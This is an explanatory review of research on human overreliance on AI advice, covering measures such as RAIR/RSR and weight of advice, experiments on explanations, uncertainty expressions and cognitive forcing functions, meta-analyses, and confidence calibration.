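# Reducing overreliance on AI advice: explanations, uncertainty expressions and cognitive forcing functions

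## What is overreliance on AI advice, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) advice means accepting the advice when it is wrong. For example, a doctor overrelies on a program if she would have correctly diagnosed a cancer on her own but drops the diagnosis because the program labels the scan as clear. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes.

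Overreliance matters for policy because many plans for using AI safely depend on a person to check its output before acting on it. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, notes that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. That defence offers little protection if users accept the failures. A second Microsoft review, *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), covers about 50 papers and extends the topic to systems that write text or code. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025), a position paper on large language models, adds that besides making immediate errors, people may gradually lose skills they stop using.

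Reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe directly, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A remedy that changes only what people say about an AI may therefore not change their decisions.

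### The standard experiment

Participants complete a series of short tasks with known right answers, such as judging whether a hotel review is genuine or which ingredient on a plate contains the most carbohydrate. An AI recommends an answer for each task. The researchers, who selected the cases or scripted the advice, know which recommendations are wrong, but the participants do not. The researchers randomly assign participants to groups that see the advice in different forms, such as alone, with reasons or with a confidence figure, and compare how often each group follows right and wrong recommendations.

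Most of the older work uses a classifier, meaning any AI, real or simulated, that recommends one option from a fixed set. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) simulated an AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time, which let them control the number and kind of mistakes it made. Schemmer and colleagues used a real classifier for hotel reviews that was 86% accurate, but picked 16 reviews per participant so that half of the recommendations were wrong. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study, but participants met errors far more often than an ordinary user of the same program would, which affects how much a remedy appears to help.

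Experiments also differ in when the advice appears. In a sequential design, participants answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer, which shows whether the advice changed their minds. In a concurrent design, they see the task and the advice together. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the concurrent design, arguing that many real decisions include no unaided first answer and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it.

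Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is also one of the remedies being tested. Buçinca and colleagues used it to make people think, so a researcher who uses this sequential design to measure overreliance may already have reduced it.

### Four ways to keep score

The simplest measure needs only the advice and the final answer:

overreliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

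underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Buçinca and colleagues define overreliance as the percentage of agreement with the AI when the AI is wrong. This measure is easy to collect and suits a concurrent design, but it doesn't show how much the AI influenced people, because someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake unaided. A comparison group without any AI gives some idea of how often this happens. On the questions where the simulated AI was wrong, people who never saw it picked the right ingredient only 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the wrong suggestion with an explanation. The wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, but about half of the answers would have been wrong without them.

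Schemmer and colleagues deal with this problem by recording each person's first answer and discarding all cases where the AI's advice agreed with it, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

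From these they compute two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both accepts every useful correction and rejects every misleading one. Overreliance in this narrower sense is 1 − RSR. The paper calls the pair of measures the appropriateness of reliance.

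Their own experiment, with 200 participants, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In the group that saw plain advice, RSR was 71.87%, so participants who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice switched to the wrong answer about 28% of the time. The simple measure would put the same group's overreliance at about 60%, because it also counts mistakes that participants had made before seeing the advice. This estimate assumes that their initial accuracy, 55.5% across all reviews, was the same on the reviews where the AI was wrong. They would then have kept a right answer on about 40% of those reviews (0.555 × 0.7187) and ended up agreeing with the AI on the rest.

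The two ratios also separate effects that a single score would combine. When the researchers added explanations, RAIR rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly changed (69.45%). The explanations seem to have helped people accept good corrections, but there is no sign that they helped people resist bad ones.

These ratios leave out some of the data. A participant who sees eight wrong recommendations and whose first answer is right a little over half the time contributes perhaps four or five cases to RSR. The ratios also exclude cases where the AI confirmed a wrong first answer, although a good remedy might have made some of those people think again. Passi and colleagues use "correct AI reliance" for all agreement with right advice, including cases where the person was right from the start, so a percentage under that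 name can mean two different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, finds little research on whether they agree with one another or remain valid across domains.

Some tasks ask for a number instead of a choice, such as the calories in a meal or the price of a house. For these, researchers often use the weight of advice, which comes from older work on how people use advice from other people:

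weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose someone first guesses 300 calories, sees the advice "500" and settles on 400. The weight is (400 − 300) ÷ (500 − 300) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. It also doesn't take the correct answer into account. Moving halfway towards the advice was exactly right if the meal has 400 calories, but a mistake if it has 300. To measure overreliance, researchers therefore have to compare the weights that people give to good and to bad advice. An average weight can also mislead, since 0.5 may mean that everyone compromises or that half the people adopt the advice outright and half ignore it.

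Final accuracy is the measure that users presumably care about most, and it is a poor guide to overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues work out why for decisions with two options. Write p for the AI's accuracy and A for the share of its recommendations that a person follows. If the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy is

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

If an AI is right 75% of the time, someone who follows 60% of its recommendations, chosen at random, will be right 55% of the time. If they follow 80% instead, they will be right 65% of the time, even though they are no better at spotting the AI's errors. Any change that makes people more compliant will therefore look like an improvement, as long as the AI is right more often than not.

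A study that reports only the overall rate of appropriate reliance doesn't show whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

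A more basic objection to all of these formulas is that they judge a decision by how it turned out. Passi and colleagues discuss an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible, but the usual definition counts it as overreliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person could expect the AI to do better. The objection is strongest when the person has no information that could reveal the error. Judging case by case makes more sense when the errors follow a pattern that an attentive person could notice, and most experiments study errors of this kind.

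### How often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured overreliance on a language model using seven questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a moment's thought. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short rationale.

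People given a chatbot opened it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those given the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% right when it was set to answer incorrectly. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

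The 79.8% needs the same caution as any simple share, because the wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway and no first answers were recorded. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure of the harm. It covers all the questions with a faulty chatbot, including the roughly 47% on which people did not open the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, accuracy on the rest fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By that estimate, the chatbot caused roughly a third of the errors that people adopted from it, and they would have made most of the others alone.

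GPT-4o is an old model by now, but that matters less because the researchers scripted the errors and measured how people responded to fluent wrong answers. Newer models may give fewer such answers on questions like these, but people will not necessarily catch a larger share of them. If anything, they are likely to catch a smaller share. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people tended to overrely on highly skilled AI agents and underrely on weaker ones.

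### What a remedy has to achieve

If people rejected all AI advice, overreliance would fall to zero, but they would also miss out on correct advice. So it helps to work out what a given reduction in overreliance is worth.

If an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases and people follow 60% of its 25 wrong recommendations, they make 15 errors by following it. A remedy that lowers the rate to 40% reduces these errors to 10. It therefore prevents at most 5 errors in 100 cases, although a fall of 20 percentage points sounds large. It may prevent fewer, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person then finds the right one. With two options, only the right answer is left, but with ten, the person may choose another wrong one. If only half of the people who reject the wrong answer find the right one, the remedy prevents 2.5 errors.

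Now suppose that the remedy makes people warier in general and they reject 5 more of the 75 right recommendations. Those are 5 new errors, and the whole gain is gone. Five out of 75 is a rise in underreliance of only 6.7 points, so a remedy can cut overreliance by 20 points, raise underreliance by a third of that, and leave people exactly where they started. In general, with an AI of accuracy p, the remedy breaks even when

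rise in underreliance = fall in overreliance × (1 − p) ÷ p

If an AI is right half the time, as in the hotel-review experiment, a 20-point fall in how often people follow wrong advice offsets a 20-point rise in how often they reject correct advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same fall offsets a rise of only 2.2 points. The more accurate the AI, the less a remedy can gain by making people generally suspicious, and the more its benefit depends on whether they doubt the advice that is actually wrong. An experiment in which the AI makes many errors will therefore make any remedy that simply increases doubt look better than it would with a more accurate AI, and an experiment that reports only the wrong-advice cases cannot show whether the remedy helped overall.

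This arithmetic counts all errors equally, but they often aren't equally serious. A hospital may accept several needless second looks at a scan to catch one tumour it would otherwise have missed, so a remedy that causes as many errors as it prevents could still be well worth having there.

### Why people accept wrong advice, and three families of remedy

Many researchers explain overreliance through dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that relies on rules of thumb (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind that takes effort (System 2). Fast thinking usually works well, so people seldom switch to slow thinking. Buçinca and colleagues apply this theory to AI advice, arguing that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead act on a general impression of how competent the AI is. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists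 call need for cognition and measure with a short questionnaire. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored high on this trait used the chatbot less and were more accurate on questions where the chatbot was wrong. Dual-process theory is a simplification, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge, and some psychologists criticize it, but it has shaped the design of many remedies for overreliance.

Passi and colleagues sort those remedies into three families. Explanations give a reason or supporting detail with the advice, on the assumption that people will check it and that checking takes less work than solving the task. For example, when an AI claims that a maze has a way through, a line drawn along the path lets anyone confirm the claim at a glance. Uncertainty expressions, such as a percentage, a highlighted word or a phrase like "I'm not sure", tell people how likely the advice is to be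 wrong, on the assumption that they will focus their checking on the doubtful cases. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick acceptance when people are deciding, for instance by imposing a delay or requiring them to give their own answer first, on the assumption that they could catch the error if they stopped to think. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

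The three families of remedies overlap. Passi and colleagues list a language model's critique of its own answer as both an explanation and a forcing function, since it gives reasons and also interrupts the user. They also warn that remedies from all three families can go wrong. People can find an explanation convincing even when it contains fabrications. A language model's stated confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. Forcing functions add mental work and can lower people's opinion of the output, which may lead to underreliance.

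## Do explanations help people reject a classifier's mistakes?

Much of the early work on explaining AI advice was based on the hope that people who can see why a program recommends something will notice when the reasons are bad and reject the advice. For example, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, mention a program that diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark on the scan that lies outside the lung. A doctor who sees that the program relied on this mark should stop trusting the diagnosis.

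In most experiments with classifiers, explanations have not helped people reject the classifier's mistakes. They often make people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice. Explanations have reduced overreliance in a few tasks, where they made errors much easier to find.

### What a classifier's explanation looks like

Most classifiers don't reason in words, so researchers have to compute an explanation from the model. The explanation is usually a set of feature weights, numbers showing how strongly each part of the input pushed the classifier towards or away from its answer. In a loan application, the features might be the borrower's income and past defaults. In a text, the features are words, and the interface usually highlights the most influential ones instead of showing numbers.

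Fok and Weld use the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Suppose a classifier judges the review by adding up these (invented) weights:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| wowed | +1.2 |
| engaging | +0.9 |
| disappointment | −0.8 |
| terrible | −1.0 |

The sum is +0.3, so the classifier wrongly labels the review positive. An interface that explains only this label highlights "wowed" and "engaging". Both words are sensible reasons to call a review positive, so the highlights don't look suspicious. People will find the mistake only if they read to the end of the review, as they would have to without the AI.

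### Explanations for reviews and law-school questions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in many experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In one experiment on fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0%. In such cases, explanations can raise accuracy just by getting people to follow the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used AIs about as accurate as their participants. They asked whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, which they call complementary performance.

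The study recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Participants learned the right answer after each item. In the review tasks, they earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it just by copying the AI.

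Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. One version of the explanation gave reasons only for the recommended answer, and another gave reasons for the two most likely answers. An "adaptive" version added reasons for the second most likely answer only when the AI's confidence was low. For most of the review groups, a method called LIME chose the words to highlight. It makes many small changes to a text, records how the classifier's prediction changes, and estimates how much each word matters. For other review groups, a researcher picked the phrases by hand. All the LSAT explanations were short arguments that a researcher prepared with help from a study guide.

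People working alone classified beer reviews correctly 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. Adding highlighted reasons for the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Hand-picked explanations also did not do significantly better than those generated by LIME, so poor explanations from the software were probably not the main problem.

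Overall accuracy can stay flat while overreliance gets much worse. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, showing people reasons for the AI's recommended answer made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of 5.25 points on the other 8.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw reasons for its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, so participants may have noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This can't fully explain the difference, because people who saw only the AI's confidence got the same feedback on the same mistakes. Perhaps the highlights made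 the mistakes look worse, but the experiment did not test this.

The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so people who simply became more doubtful would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations as the designers hoped. The researchers coded a sample of comments in which people described how they used the AI. Among those who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. A further 9% used the highlights to read faster, which is a benefit but might also make people miss a negative ending.

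Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to everyone who got its advice, which made it harder for explanations to help further. The confidence was already a good warning, because seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the half where its confidence was lower. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations would help more than a recommendation alone. Schemmer and colleagues made that comparison and found no sign that explanations helped people resist wrong advice.

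### A sign of competence, or not worth the effort to check?

One possible reason explanations raise acceptance is that people treat them as a general sign of competence, without examining the reasons given. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations containing no information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. The paper also cites a study in which people complied more often with a request to use a photocopier when it came with an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"). The recommender experiment measured trust, not behaviour, so it is weak evidence about overreliance.

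Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They can follow the AI, solve the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the AI's answer. Following the AI takes almost no effort but will sometimes lead to a mistake, which people can avoid by spending the time and effort to check whether the advice is right. They don't have to weigh this consciously and need only a rough sense of whether checking is worth the trouble.

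The paper makes the argument in words, but a simple formula helps to see what follows from it. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, a right answer is worth b to the person, and checking costs c and always leads to the right answer. Following the AI is then worth p × b on average, and checking is worth b − c. Checking pays when

c < (1 − p) × b

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking its advice is worthwhile if the person would do it for less than 10 cents. If a right answer earns one cent, the limit falls to a fifth of a cent, so hardly anyone should check.

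An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering the effort of checking the AI's advice. It won't help if reading it takes as much work as solving the task, or if the task is so easy that people were solving it anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier experiments mostly studied such cases. For example, estimating the calories in each ingredient of a meal is about as hard as estimating the total.

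Under the same formula, if the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, the most people can gain by checking falls from 10 cents to 1 cent. It then makes sense for them to check less, and they will miss a larger share of the few remaining errors.

### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied these costs and benefits in experiments where people solved mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, the interface also highlighted the AI's path. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so people could find the error by tracing it. Participants practised with feedback, then solved the test mazes without it.

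| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion with or without a highlighted path | Less overreliance with the path in hard mazes, no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | Paths that make errors more obvious, hard mazes only | Less overreliance the more obvious the error, down to 0% |
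| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per right answer, hard mazes only | Less overreliance with the larger bonus, and with the path |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people give up to get an explanation | People gave up more for explanations that saved more effort |

The total is 731 people, because the second and third studies reused groups from earlier ones.

In the first study, the mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Without explanations, people overrelied more in medium mazes than in easy ones, as expected if people check less when checking takes more work. Highlighting the path made no difference in the easy mazes. In the medium mazes, the estimated reduction in overreliance was 0.92, but the 95% credible interval included zero (−0.31 to 2.08). In the hard mazes, there was a clear reduction of 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76). These estimates appear to be log-odds, in which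 case highlighting the path in the hard mazes cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion to about a sixth. Someone who would otherwise have followed half of the wrong suggestions would have followed about 15%. An unplanned analysis found that people's accuracy in the hard mazes also rose.

The written directions in the second study listed every step of the path ("left, up, right"). They contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each step through the maze themselves. People overrelied on the AI more with the directions than with the highlighted path, and an exploratory analysis found no difference in overreliance between the directions and no explanation.

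The third study tested two ways of making errors stand out. One ended the path at the wall it had illegally crossed, and the other coloured everything after the wall blue. Nobody in the blue group followed a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. The result also has little practical use, since software that can detect where a path breaks the rules could simply withhold the suggestion.

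In the fourth study, each participant did half of the mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, and the highlighted path helped again in this new group, which makes the main result much more credible. The effect of the bonus also suggests that studies of badly paid online participants may overstate how often people would accept wrong advice when they care about the answer.

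In the fifth study, people could do a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion, or for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The lower offer started at 50 credits and moved up or down with each choice, to find the point where a person had no preference between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They evidently valued an explanation by how much work it would save them.

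These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but not how often they will do so outside mazes. An explanation of a maze solution can contain an obvious error, such as a path through a wall, but a classifier's highlighted words have no equivalent. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier preregistered two studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the text supporting the AI's answer. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large. They suspect that the hard version was too easy, since people could skim five paragraphs for keywords. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data. Many practical tasks are probably more like skimming a few paragraphs than solving a 50 × 50 maze.

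The maze results also count somewhat against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. If they did, the written directions should have increased overreliance, and they didn't. But a long list of turns is not a very impressive explanation, and a fluent argument might still increase overreliance.

Effort alone doesn't explain the results of Bansal and colleagues either. An explanation that saves no work should leave overreliance unchanged, but their explanations made people less accurate when the advice was wrong in two of the three tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. This would explain why the explanations didn't help, but not why they made people less accurate.

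However, the two accounts are compatible, because an explanation can make checking easier and also make it seem less necessary. A person's decision to check depends on how accurate they believe the AI is. If an explanation raises this belief from 80% to 90%, and 50 cents are at stake, the expected gain from checking falls from 10 cents to 5. Overreliance will rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. To separate the effects, an experiment would have to record how accurate people think the AI is with and without explanations.

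### Can the person verify the answer?

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, propose that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compare good explanations to solutions of computer science problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take extremely long to find a way of colouring a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. A highlighted path through a maze also makes an answer easy to check, as does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace.

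An explanation of this kind can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly, and a person who labels 80% correctly on her own and can always tell whether the AI is right. She accepts the AI's correct answers and labels the other images herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. The gain comes from images that the AI labels correctly and she would have got wrong.

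Feature weights rarely allow this. The AI can be wrong for reasons that look good, as with the film review, or right for reasons that look bad, in which case a person who rejects its advice will make a mistake. Even someone who correctly spots a bad reason usually still has to solve the problem from scratch. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could let a person verify the answer, because it partly depends on things nobody knows yet.

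Fok and Weld support their rule with a table of 29 published results. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

The neat pattern in the table is a good reason to test the rule, but it is only a weak test of it. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results had already been published. Bansal and colleagues had also listed one of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, among the cases where the AI alone did better.

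Bansal and colleagues' results mostly fit the rule. Highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive, and a short argument for one LSAT option doesn't prove that the other options are wrong. The improvement on wrong advice about books fits less well, because the highlights in book reviews were no easier to verify than those in beer reviews.

The maze studies show that an explanation must make verification easy, not just possible. A highlighted path proves the answer in both small and large mazes, but it clearly reduced overreliance only in the large ones. Written directions also prove the answer, but they did not help. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree and saying that an explanation must sufficiently reduce the effort of checking. Once the rule includes effort, its predictions are close to those of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

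The rule is also stricter than necessary if the goal is just to reduce overreliance. A doctor who sees that the program relied on a mark outside the lung can reject its diagnosis without knowing the right one. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose a fatal flaw like this, but think this happens too rarely to help much in most tasks.

### What the meta-analyses found

Single experiments have given conflicting results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval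 −0.39 to −0.07).

Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give these features less attention.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The analysis measured overall performance, which can stay the same if an explanation helps people when the advice is right and misleads them when it is wrong. It also put all explanations in one category, so a highlighted path through a maze counted the same as a few highlighted words. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to find out. The analysis does show that just adding an explanation of some kind does not reliably improve decisions.

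The type of task mattered more. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produced open-ended work such as text or images, they seemed to do slightly better (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the AI can fill in many routine parts, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then has to choose between the two.

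People also need some skill at a task to recognise bad advice about it. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and a 73% accurate AI for two tasks. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations will do little to help people who don't know enough about the task to judge them.

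*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and reports a more favourable result for explanations. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results). The gain over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

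This comparison was exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, including how good the AI was. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Even if explanations did cause the larger gain, they may only have persuaded people to follow a good AI more often, without helping anyone catch an error. Bansal and colleagues found this problem in the experiments before 2020.

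## Does a confidence score help people decide when to follow a classifier?

People given an explanation still have to work out whether a recommendation is wrong. A confidence score estimates how likely the recommendation is to be right, so people can follow the AI when the score is high and use their own judgement when it is low. In several experiments, people did follow advice more often when its score was high. Relying on the score in this way improves decisions only if the score is accurate and people can do better than the AI when the score is low, which they often can't.

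### What a score means and where it comes from

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a well-calibrated AI gives 200 recommendations with a score of 80%, about 160 of them should be right. This match between score and accuracy has to hold for every score. An AI that is right 70% of the time when it shows 90%, and 90% of the time when it shows 70%, is badly calibrated even if its average score equals its average accuracy.

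Before choosing an option, a classifier usually computes a raw number for each one. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. Suppose a program that examines photographs of moles gives "benign" a raw number of 2.2 and "cancer" a raw number of 0. The share for "benign" is

e^2.2 ÷ (e^2.2 + e^0) = 9.03 ÷ 10.03 = 0.90

An interface may show "benign, 90%", but the way the score is calculated doesn't guarantee that the AI is right in 90% of such cases. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that their calibration got worse even as they made fewer errors.

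The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides each raw number by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the score falls from 90% to 75%. "Benign" still has the larger number, so the recommendation stays the same. Developers choose T by taking cases with known answers and finding the value that makes those answers most probable, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains.

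Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how far confidence scores are from actual accuracy. They group cases with similar scores, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a network to forecast rain and found that its calibration error was 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. A different correction, which fits a rising curve from the raw scores to the observed frequencies, cut this error to 0.008 and left accuracy at about 80%.

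A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to follow a classifier. If the classifier is right 75% of the time and shows 75% confidence in every case, the score doesn't help people tell which quarter of its recommendations are wrong.

### When to follow the AI and when to decide alone

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, and an AI with calibrated confidence scores is right 75% of the time. If she is equally accurate on all types of cases, she should follow the AI when its score is above 70% and otherwise decide alone. Her gain depends on how widely the scores vary and how accurate she is on the cases with low scores. In the table below, the AI gives a higher score to half of the cases and a lower score to the rest.

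| AI's two scores | Her own accuracy on the same two groups | Accuracy if she follows only the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 70% and 70% | 75% |
| 85% and 65% | 70% and 70% | 77.5% |
| 95% and 55% | 70% and 70% | 82.5% |
| 95% and 55% | 85% and 55% | 75% |
| 95% and 55% | 55% and 85% | 90% |

In the first three rows, her accuracy rises only because the scores spread further apart. In the last two, the AI and its scores stay the same, and she is still right 70% of the time overall. Compared with always following the AI, using the score gains her nothing if the same cases are hard for both of them, but 15 points if she is good at the cases that are hard for the AI.

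She should therefore compare the AI's score with her own accuracy on that kind of case, not with her overall accuracy. If h(c) is her accuracy on cases where the score is c, the best she can do by using the score to choose between the AI's answer and her own is

best accuracy = average of max(c, h(c))

If c is larger than h(c) everywhere, she should always follow the AI, and the score makes no difference to what she should do.

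### The income experiment

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use scores in this way. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight of the person's attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and, for each one, how many out of ten people with that attribute earned that much. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

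The experiment varied three things, which made eight conditions with nine people in each:

- Participants either saw a confidence score or didn't. The score took the form of a sentence telling them how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.
- They either saw the AI's prediction or had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing it.
- The AI used either all eight attributes or all except marital status. In the second version, participants knew that they had information the AI lacked.

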